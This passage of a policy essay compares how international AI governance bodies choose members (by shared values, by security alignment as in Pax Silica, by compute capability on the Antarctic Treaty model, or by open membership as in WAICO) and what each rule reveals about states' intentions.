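It also weakens the claim that stated principles separate members of the values-based clubs from outsiders. A Chinese official could reasonably point out that China accepted the text and remained outside. The OECD might answer that adherents are expected to implement the Recommendation, which goes further than welcoming a G20 statement. But the difference is small, because there is no penalty for implementing it badly.

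### Safety institutes, the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe

Other arrangements among like-minded states have different requirements. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government bodies that study and test advanced models. Kerry and colleagues say it was announced in November 2024 and list Britain, the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore and the EU among the governments involved. The institutes grew out of the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. China joined that summit's declaration but not the later one in Seoul, and has its own safety network.

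Members mainly contribute technical staff who can evaluate models. Providing these staff costs money, but it tests a state's capability more than its intentions. A hostile government with good engineers could easily provide them, and might want a close view of other countries' testing methods for harmful purposes.

The Hiroshima process requires even less of governments, because its code of conduct is for companies that develop AI. Governments outside the G7 can support the code by joining a Friends Group, and 49 had done so by early 2025. A country with no advanced AI developers gives up nothing by joining. If a country does have them, the OECD's system for reporting on how companies follow the code might embarrass those developers, but the code is voluntary.

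The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding. The Council's members could join from the start, as could the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Any other state needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. China took no part in the negotiations, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The convention needed five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members.

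Of all these arrangements, the convention comes closest to making membership a real burden. Parties must protect people whose rights AI systems threaten, provide remedies and report to one another, which should be harder for an abusive government to accept than for a law-abiding one. But parties have some choice about how to deal with private companies, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, so a state could ratify it and keep a secret military AI project.

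### Depth and coordination instead of detection

Defenders can fairly reply that these groups were never meant to catch cheats. GPAI draws on more than 500 experts to produce research and policy advice, and a state that contributes little to a report on AI and jobs has not really cheated the other members. Much of the OECD's work also concerns coordination, where states benefit from doing the same thing and have little reason to defect once they have agreed. According to the OECD report, for example, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use the OECD's definition of an AI system. A government would gain nothing by secretly using a different one.

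The reply is persuasive for work of this kind, so an entry rule that is easy to meet is not a defect. But some have hoped for more from such bodies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2019 suggestion by the researcher Allan Dafoe that multilateral organisations could let participants "signal sincere commitment" to beneficial AI. Joining an organisation provides that signal only if the entry requirements are demanding, and GPAI's are too easy to meet.

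The reply also does not explain why some states should be excluded. If members have nothing to cheat on, the only reason to keep a state out is that it would make agreement slower or shallower. That is plausible for the G7, but GPAI has 47 members and decides by consensus, so it loses most of the advantage of a small group. It can still benefit from having members with similar views, though admitting Saudi Arabia makes them less alike. The dispute over its secretariat also shows that states with the same principles can reach deadlock over money and control.

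Cheating would matter much more if these bodies took on tasks such as sharing unreleased models or limiting how fast companies develop them. Members could then steal secrets or evade limits, and their endorsement of the OECD principles would give little assurance that they wouldn't. Agreement among like-minded states is also not enough for some problems. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation to happen among such states, but they accept that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them.

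## Membership by security alignment: Pax Silica and proposals for an allied AI coalition

Governments that doubt another state's commitment to its stated principles can instead decide membership by security alignment, meaning which side the state would take in a conflict. Supporters of this rule see advanced AI as a security good, closer to missile technology than to trade statistics. They argue that a model that finds flaws in banking software may also find them in an air-defence system, so a government should share its best models, and the chips that train them, only with states it expects to support it in a conflict.

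Allies also have a long record of each other's behaviour. The United States has had a security treaty with Japan for more than seventy years, so American officials know a great deal about Japanese intentions and don't need demanding entry conditions to learn more.

### Lead first, then offer terms

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better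 off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who works on AI policy, borrowed from the same programme in *Chips for Peace*. Members of his proposed coalition would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety, share its benefits widely, and coordinate export controls so that non-members could not undercut them.

Amodei asks newcomers for political support, which a government could give while still developing AI recklessly. O'Keefe instead asks them to regulate AI, and a government that wants to race gives up more by regulating than one that doesn't. A state's willingness to regulate could therefore reveal something about its intentions for AI, if other members could check whether it enforced its rules.

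Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than his position. He still wants the coalition to stay ahead, but by 2026 he was discussing how much of their lead democracies could give up to slow down. The lead now has to provide time for caution as well as bargaining power. These uses compete, because a coalition that uses six months of its lead for safety has six months less to bargain with.

### What Pax Silica asks and offers

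The United States launched Pax Silica, the nearest thing to an allied AI coalition, in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, the first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and by August there were 25 signatories. Lider's *SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci*, a Croatian report, lists the others as the EU, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, the Philippines and Kazakhstan.

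Washington seems to choose members for a mixture of political friendliness and useful assets, such as Kazakhstan's minerals. Formal alliances do not explain the list, since India and Kazakhstan have no defence treaty with the United States, while Canada, a NATO member, is missing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticisms including the initiative's omission of Canada and Mexico and its lack of binding force. When the Emirates joined, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, called it a "real coalition of capabilities", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026).

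Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits a state to very little. Governments affirm a shared vision, encourage joint work on supply chains, and say they understand the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. They "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no deadlines, provides for no inspectors, has no procedure for expelling a member, and does not stop signatories from joining other initiatives. Croatia is affected by the EU's signature, and its digital ministry told Lider that the Declaration is not binding.

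Some states offer more than a signature. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre for electronics manufacturing, which activists oppose because it may displace farming and fishing communities. In November its officials still expected to sign a framework agreement by the end of the year, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Giving up the land is a real sacrifice, but a government planning to misuse AI could do it as easily as one that wasn't.

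The gains from membership are easier to identify. An Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, said membership would speed up American security screening of his country's investments and give it access to technology that many countries lack. Helberg has also announced a "Pax Pass", which would give members faster customs processing for AI goods shipped through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

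In June 2026, 35 countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement committing them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said at the signing event that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", which is almost the reverse of O'Keefe's first commitment. A government that wanted to limit dangerous development might have found the statement harder to sign than one that didn't.

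### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. Three weeks later it became one of the 29 founders of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation based in Shanghai. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both documents.

In August, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. In the letter, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that a state could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways", and that countries joining both would lose their place in the American coalition. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials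 would change it first.

That was a marked change of tone from the launch, when the department described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune.

In October, Kazakhstan was still the only one of the 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also names Qatar as a WAICO founder, but this conflicts with RUSI and Reuters and may be a mistake.

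On 15 November, ten Pax Silica members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they should protect from "hostile actors" and resolved to set up working groups. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did fourteen other members, including the EU and Germany. The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, so Kazakhstan's absence probably has more to do with when it joined than with any punishment. Washington could still demote a state without expelling it by using the working groups as an inner circle.

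### What exclusivity would reveal

A coalition that demands exclusivity requires each member to give up whatever it would gain from the rival organisation. That loss is large for states with close ties to China and nearly zero for the rest. Japan would lose almost nothing by promising to stay out of WAICO, so Washington would learn nothing new from its promise. The demand tests only states between the two sides, such as Kazakhstan, which has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office.

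*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as turning the pact into a loyalty test. Loyalty to Washington differs from restraint in developing AI, and a test that detects loyalty well can be useless for identifying restraint. Suppose that half of 100 candidate states lean towards Washington, and that half of each group would honour a limit on dangerous AI development. If 90% of the Washington-leaning states and 20% of the others accept exclusivity, 55 states join, of which 45 lean towards Washington. The Washington-leaning share rises from 50% among candidates to 82% among members, but the share that would honour the limit stays at 50%. Even if 60% of the Washington-leaning states and 40% of the others would honour it, the share among members would be just 56%.

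Acceptance might not reveal loyalty. RUSI reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the wait for an American export licence delayed the first. A planned data-centre complex is to use 100,000 more American-designed processors. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, that might show only how badly it needs those chips. The pressure to leave would then come from export licensing, which Washington controlled before Pax Silica existed.

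The threat also has to be believable. *Pax Silica vs WAICO*, a column in La Prensa, argues that expelling Kazakhstan would defeat Pax Silica's purpose, because the initiative needs Kazakh minerals to reduce its dependence on China. A government that expects Washington to back down can ignore the demand without fear of expulsion. Washington can also more easily see which organisations a state has joined than which models it runs, because anyone can download the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. The column cites a Hugging Face report of more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

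The episode does not clearly support Conjecture M2. Washington did draft harder terms after a member's double signature gave it reason for doubt, but Reuters describes the aim as starving China of resources for AI, and Washington would have that motive even if it knew exactly what Kazakhstan wanted.

### How often alignment decides who gets in

Pax Silica is a single, new initiative. The main source of evidence over a longer period is *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), in which the political scientist Christina Davis argues that international organisations work much like social clubs, whose members favour friends and keep out rivals. She collected the membership rules of more than 300 organisations and found that even those with narrow technical tasks or claims to be universal often select members this way. Vague entry rules make this easier by letting existing members decide case by case.

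The main statistical estimate comes from an earlier article by Davis and Tyler Pratt, *The Forces of Attraction* (2021), which covers membership of 231 economic institutions from 1949 to 2014. They found that having a foreign policy close to that of existing members made a country more likely to join and remain, even though these institutions were for economic cooperation and not defence. Shared alliances are one sign of such closeness.

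Davis and Pratt then used a finite mixture model to compare this explanation with an economic one. The method assumes that some membership decisions follow one theory and some follow the other, and estimates the share each explains. Geopolitical alignment accounted for nearly half of the decisions.

That is a large share for bodies that deal with trade and finance, and alignment probably matters at least as much for AI. However, friendly countries also trade more with each other, so the effect of alignment is hard to separate from that of trade, and a statistical pattern cannot show ministers' motives. The estimate also measures only how states choose members, not whether the organisations then worked better.

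Davis's findings suggest a different mechanism from M2. In the clubs she describes, members admit states that are already their friends. This may explain why GPAI admitted Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner, despite GPAI's values test. It also makes a restricted AI club weak evidence for M2, because governments would probably have favoured their friends anyway.

### The rival left outside

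The main objection to an allied coalition is that it excludes the states it most needs to restrain. By Stanford HAI's count of notable models, the other members of Pax Silica add only seven to the American total, even if France is included because the EU signed, while China has 30. An agreement among allies to test or limit frontier models would therefore cover little more than an American law would.

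Defenders answer that allies matter as suppliers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. If these countries withhold their products together, they can slow China's development without its consent. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already see Pax Silica as a club able to enforce such chokepoints. This is a good argument for including the Netherlands, but withholding products would not make Chinese developers more careful with the chips they have. American policy has also been less strict than the argument requires. Helberg defended exports of advanced chips to China in the month Pax Silica launched, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

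Amodei proposes that the excluded rival join later, on the coalition's terms, once it can no longer win. This requires the coalition's lead to grow well beyond the present six months or so, and the rival to wait while that happens. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that fears another will gain a decisive AI advantage may prefer a preventive war, and Amodei's coalition would be openly seeking that kind of advantage.

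The Trump administration has in effect given a third answer, which is to run the club and talk to China separately. It announced the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" but said the two governments were still in contact about the meeting, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). So the talks had continued despite the club, but they had not produced much, since the emergency channel for AI incidents that the two sides discussed in September was still not working in mid-November.

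## Membership by capability: from Antarctic research to AI compute

Some proposals for AI agreements would admit states based on their capabilities rather than their stated intentions or alliances. An agreement can reduce a danger only if it covers the states able to cause it, and a government with no large data centres or AI developers may have nothing to restrain, however good its intentions. A capability threshold is meant to match membership to the states the problem involves. Governments have run Antarctica under a similar rule for more than sixty years.

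### Who decides in Antarctica

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. All twelve had done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide scientific programme. The treaty bans military activity on the continent and lets the states that make decisions under it inspect one another's stations. Any member of the United Nations may join, and 58 states now belong. Joining commits a state to the treaty's rules but does not by itself give it a say in decisions.

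The "consultative parties" meet every year and make decisions under the treaty. The twelve signatories have this status automatically. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) sets out the requirements for states that joined later. Article IX(2) requires "substantial" scientific research in Antarctica and gives two examples, establishing a station and sending an expedition. Since 1998 an applicant must also have accepted the treaty's protocol on environmental protection. Finally, the existing consultative parties must agree by consensus, meaning that none formally objects. Seventeen states have qualified, so there are now 29 consultative parties, exactly half the membership.

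Poland was the first to qualify. It opened its Arctowski station in February 1977 and became a consultative party that July. India qualified in September 1983 on the basis of two expeditions, a few weeks after joining the treaty and before it had finished a permanent station. China opened its Great Wall station in February 1985 and qualified in October. None of the several American allies that could have vetoed the two communist states, Poland and China, did so.

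Requiring a research station for membership reveals little about a government's intentions, because a station costs an exploitative government about as much as a cooperative one. Having a station shows that a government cares enough about Antarctica to spend money there. The founders relied on inspections to deal with bad intentions. American inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations as recently as January 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from that year's meeting.

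### Belarus, Canada and the veto

Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021, and both are still waiting. Belarus seems to have the better case on the treaty's two examples. It has a seasonal station and was on its 17th expedition when Diplomatic Courier compared the applications, whereas Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme.

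Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted both Belarus's and Canada's applications. Ukraine, a consultative party, has blocked Belarus, which supported the invasion, and Russia and China have blocked Canada (Daily Maverick, 2026). The stated grounds have been mostly scientific. Shibata (2024) quotes the final report of the 2024 meeting, in which many parties cited "current political circumstances" against Belarus and others doubted the quality of its science. The recorded objection to Canada was that it had reported too few national activities through the treaty's information system. Diplomatic Courier calls the scientific reasons "little more than excuses". Ferrada argues more carefully that the criteria still matter but that every government applies them through its own political judgement, which I think is closer to the record.

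Opposition to one application also made opposition to the other more likely. Japan, which hosted the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, urged the parties to judge each applicant separately. Ukraine supported Canada and a third applicant, Türkiye, and wanted to postpone the decision on Belarus. India argued for admitting all three or none, according to Odessa Journal. The parties reached no consensus on any of the three and expect to return to them in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

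Majority voting would probably break the deadlock without making the decision less political. According to a Ukrainian account in Diplomatic Courier, 18 of the 29 consultative parties opposed Belarus's application in 2024, so Belarus would have lost a majority vote. Canada might well have won one, even though it has no station in Antarctica and Belarus does.

Consensus also gets harder to reach as a club grows. Poland needed twelve governments not to object, and an applicant today needs 29. If each government independently had a 5% chance of objecting, Poland would have had a 54% chance of approval and today's applicant would have about a 23% chance.

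A state that qualifies also gains a veto over policy. An overwhelming majority at the Hiroshima meeting wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, but the meeting agreed only to monitoring, research and the protections already available. In the related body that manages fishing, China and Russia blocked a krill conservation measure, and Daily Maverick reports that other parties blamed its lapse for the region's highest catch in decades. A capability test admits states with fishing fleets, and the consensus rule then lets them refuse limits on fishing.

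### Counting AI compute

An AI agreement could have two tiers of membership, like the Antarctic Treaty. Any state could sign and accept basic rules, such as testing models before release, but only states with substantial AI activity would decide the rules. The nearest equivalent of a research station is AI compute, which is expensive, physical and easier to count than talent. The agreement could therefore define "substantial" as a specific amount of compute.

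Estimates of who has the compute differ in what they count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), use Epoch AI's data on large clusters, grouped by the country where the clusters are located. Those data cover only 10–20% of world capacity. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups chips by the company that owns them, and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

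| What the estimate counts | As of | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location | July 2025 | 74% | 14% | Haag |
| Chips, by country where they ended up | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

China's share is also larger when measured in power rather than computing capacity, probably because its chips do less computing per watt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario project, measures the ownership data in gigawatts and puts China's share at about 11%.

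With a threshold of 10% of world compute, the United States passes on every estimate, while China passes comfortably, sits on the line or falls short by almost half, depending on the estimate. At 4%, China passes on every estimate, and so does the EU if it counts as one member, with 4.8% in Haag's figures. Those figures leave about 7% for everyone else, so at most one more state could pass, and probably none would. At 1%, no more than seven states outside the EU could join the United States, China and the EU. The data on compute clusters are too incomplete to settle which states those would be, but Britain and Japan are plausible members, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and India are planning data centres large enough to make them candidates.

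A looser test would admit any country with commercial cloud data centres equipped to train AI. A census reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 24 such countries, and 33 with AI chips of some kind. A stricter test would count only compute that developers used to train leading models. On a chart by Poleg, with data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute, so almost any threshold would admit only those two. There is no obvious threshold that would admit more than two or three countries but fewer than two dozen.

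### Sixteen seats at the AI summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) applies capability criteria to an existing forum, the summits that began at Bletchley Park. Its many co-authors include Duncan Snidal, one of the three scholars behind the conjectures on membership, though co-authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation. They wrote before the Paris summit of February 2025, which expected more than 90 countries, and worried that such a broad meeting would lose its focus on the most advanced systems.

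One proposal would create two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and its members would set the agenda and choose the hosts. Track 2 would bring together a wider set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The suggested criteria for Track 1 are national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over developers of state-of-the-art systems, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or developing regulation. On that basis, the proposal lists sixteen potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers.

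All sixteen members on the list attended the Bletchley summit. Thirteen other participants, including Brazil, Israel, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, would lose their place in the main track. The EU and five of its member states would hold six of the seats. Only six of the fifteen countries on the list built any of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. The EU would be a seventh member with a notable model if France's also counted for it. The list therefore reflects a much broader idea of capability than a compute threshold of 4%, which would admit about three members.

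A broad definition is harder to game because a government can't qualify just by buying chips. But it also gives existing members more room to choose the applicants they like, as the word "substantial" does in the Antarctic Treaty. Velasco and colleagues mention computing power, followed by a question mark, as one possible criterion. They list two drawbacks of fixed criteria: a few powerful states might dominate, and governments would struggle to agree on what is fair.

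### What capability leaves unknown

A state's compute is a guide to how much its choices matter, but it reveals very little about what the state will choose. A compute threshold for membership may even favor exploitative states. Suppose that 20% of cooperative states and 30% of exploitative ones build enough compute to qualify, because governments seeking dominance invest more. If half the candidates were cooperative, only 40% of the members would be.

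The founders of a small club of capable states would choose the same members even if they knew every state's intentions, because they want the states whose AI matters most to be inside. Such a club is therefore not evidence for Conjecture M2. It fits M1 better, since two or three members can watch and punish one another more easily than thirty can.

Supporters of a capability test can accept that it doesn't measure intentions and leave that problem to inspection. The Antarctic Treaty is decent evidence that this can work, as the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little in 1959 and the treaty has lasted. But a secret military post on the ice would have threatened few people and been hard to hide and supply. An illegal training run could be much more dangerous and might look like any other work in a data centre.

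### Building to qualify

A capability threshold for membership gives states a reason to build up that capability. Poland and China each opened an Antarctic station a few months before they qualified as consultative parties to the Antarctic Treaty. An extra station did Antarctica little harm, but an extra data centre adds to the capacity that an AI agreement may exist to control.

The strength of this incentive depends on how negotiators write the threshold. World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the threshold is a share of the total, a state with 10% that stopped building would have about 3% a year later. It would have to more than triple its compute every year to keep its vote, so a state that paused for safety would lose it. If the threshold is a fixed amount of compute, a state with a tenth of that amount, growing at the world's pace,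 would pass it within two years, and membership would soon stop being selective.

Negotiators could instead base membership on capability at a past date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, so India did not gain that status by testing one in 1974. A past cut-off removes the reward for building capability, but it would soon be outdated in a field that changes this fast, because a country that became important three years later would have no vote.

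The incentive to build compute to qualify for membership may be small. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, and the prospect of joining an AI agreement would hardly have changed that figure. A compute threshold for membership would matter most to a government just below it.

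Compute is also an unreliable guide to capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, after three years a state could reach that ability with 1/27 of the original compute. Stanford HAI cites a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This is limited evidence about compute, because parameter count measures a model's size, not the compute used to train it. National compute totals can also mislead because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A country could therefore qualify for membership with chips that mostly run ordinary commercial services.

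Better algorithms help the leaders too, so the states with the most chips should still build the most capable models. This is a good argument for using compute as a yardstick if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, but a poor one if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, because states below the threshold would get there a few years later.

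### Rented chips and foreign owners

The Carnegie Endowment judged in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they used remotely in Southeast Asia. If those chips are in Malaysia, they count as Malaysia's compute by location but as China's by use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected such remote access to supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

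Estimates of China's compute are higher when they count everything China can use, not just what its companies officially own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up imported, domestically made, smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a world total of around 20 million at the end of 2025, which would put China's share near 14% if the two estimates refer to similar dates. But ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right to within a factor of ten, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

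Governments would have reasons to misreport these numbers. If passing the threshold brought a vote, they might declare all their chips or even overstate the total. If it brought inspections and limits, they would want to hide some. If it brought both, declarations might be more honest, though a state planning a secret project would presumably give up the vote to hide its chips.

Foreign ownership causes a similar problem. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide so far. The Emirati government could inspect the campus or cut off its electricity, while Washington could restrict its chips and put pressure on the companies that run it. An agreement could therefore credit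 the campus to both states, but the shares of compute would then add up to more than 100%.

US control over chip exports is a further problem for a threshold meant to be neutral. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to ship top AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that data centres anywhere would need one to rent large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese firms. American companies that file monthly reports can keep receiving chips without a licence, according to NextShark. Whether Malaysia could pass a compute threshold therefore depends partly on whether the US government trusts it, so a test of capability starts to work like a test of alignment. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that providers will have to look harder at who owns and controls their customers, which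 may at least improve the data.

These problems matter less if negotiators admit the leading states by rank. The United States ranks first and China second when compute is counted by location, and no plausible correction for smuggling or renting would reverse that. The order below them is uncertain and could change with one large data centre, so ranking is a much better basis for a club of two than a club of ten.

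Any rule based on compute would also leave out states that matter for other reasons. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, yet Taiwan would meet only the lowest thresholds, if any. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres, according to the World Bank. Under the Antarctic model, they could join without a vote, as half the treaty's parties do today. But Antarctica has no permanent population, whereas AI will affect people in countries without data centres.

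## Membership open to every state: the World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN

A membership test based on values, alignment or capability would leave most countries out of decisions on AI. China's government and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argue that an organisation for governing AI should admit any state that wants to join. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the dialogue on AI that the UN set up in 2025 both follow this principle, at least on paper.

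### The case for no test

The argument for open membership is that AI affects every state. A model released in California or Hangzhou can change jobs and cybersecurity in Zambia, whose government had no say in its development. In Koremenos and colleagues' terms, the number of states involved in the problem is all of them, so any entry test leaves out some affected states. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

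On this view, sovereignty is also enough to qualify a state for membership. Every government, whatever its politics, will have to apply AI rules in its own territory, and it has less reason to apply rules it had no part in writing. A values test in effect requires a state to change its politics before it can take part. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 therefore lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and does not mention democracy as a condition.

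Supporters of open membership can also cite a 2024 count by a UN advisory body on AI. It covered seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, GPAI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all seven, and 118, mostly poorer countries, had taken part in none. The second figure supports their case better than the first, because only the seven G7 countries could have joined the G7 statement. Even so, any of the 118 could have applied to adhere to the OECD principles.

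Rational design theory also gives some support to open membership. Conjecture M3 predicts wide membership where states disagree over who gains, and poorer countries' main complaint is that a few rich ones will collect most of the benefits of AI.

### WAICO's agreement and members

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

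China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. It does not mention rules on admission, voting or withdrawal, so for now the evidence that WAICO is open to every state consists of Chinese officials' promises and the list of states that have joined.

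The RCC links the communications agencies of post-Soviet states. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

The fullest list of founders is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the motoring and lifestyle site behind Supercar Blondie. The list is probably right, because it has the ten African and twelve Asian founders reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and the same six post-Soviet members that RCC names. Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

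| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
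| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Qatar, which the Astana Times named as a founder, is not on the list. By November China's government was counting 38 founding members, one more than the July lists contain. On 6 November China's legislature approved the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to do so.

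The late signatures suggest that joining was easy. Six of the eight states sent only their ambassador or another diplomat already posted to China. GPAI, by contrast, requires applicants to show a record of responsible AI and then get every existing member's approval. But these eight signed as founders, and WAICO may treat later applicants differently once its treaty is in force.

### The coding of fifteen AI instruments

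A month before the signing, a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI governance bodies and documents. Their paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorts the fifteen by how they admit members. Four are open to every state: WAICO, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, which count as one case. Four have a values test: GPAI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe's convention and the network of AI safety institutes. Three are regional, and three are clubs, though the team did not include clubs among the categories it defined. The OECD principles are alone in a capability category, which is odd because countries outside the OECD join them by endorsing their values.

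The team also scored how strongly each text emphasises certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

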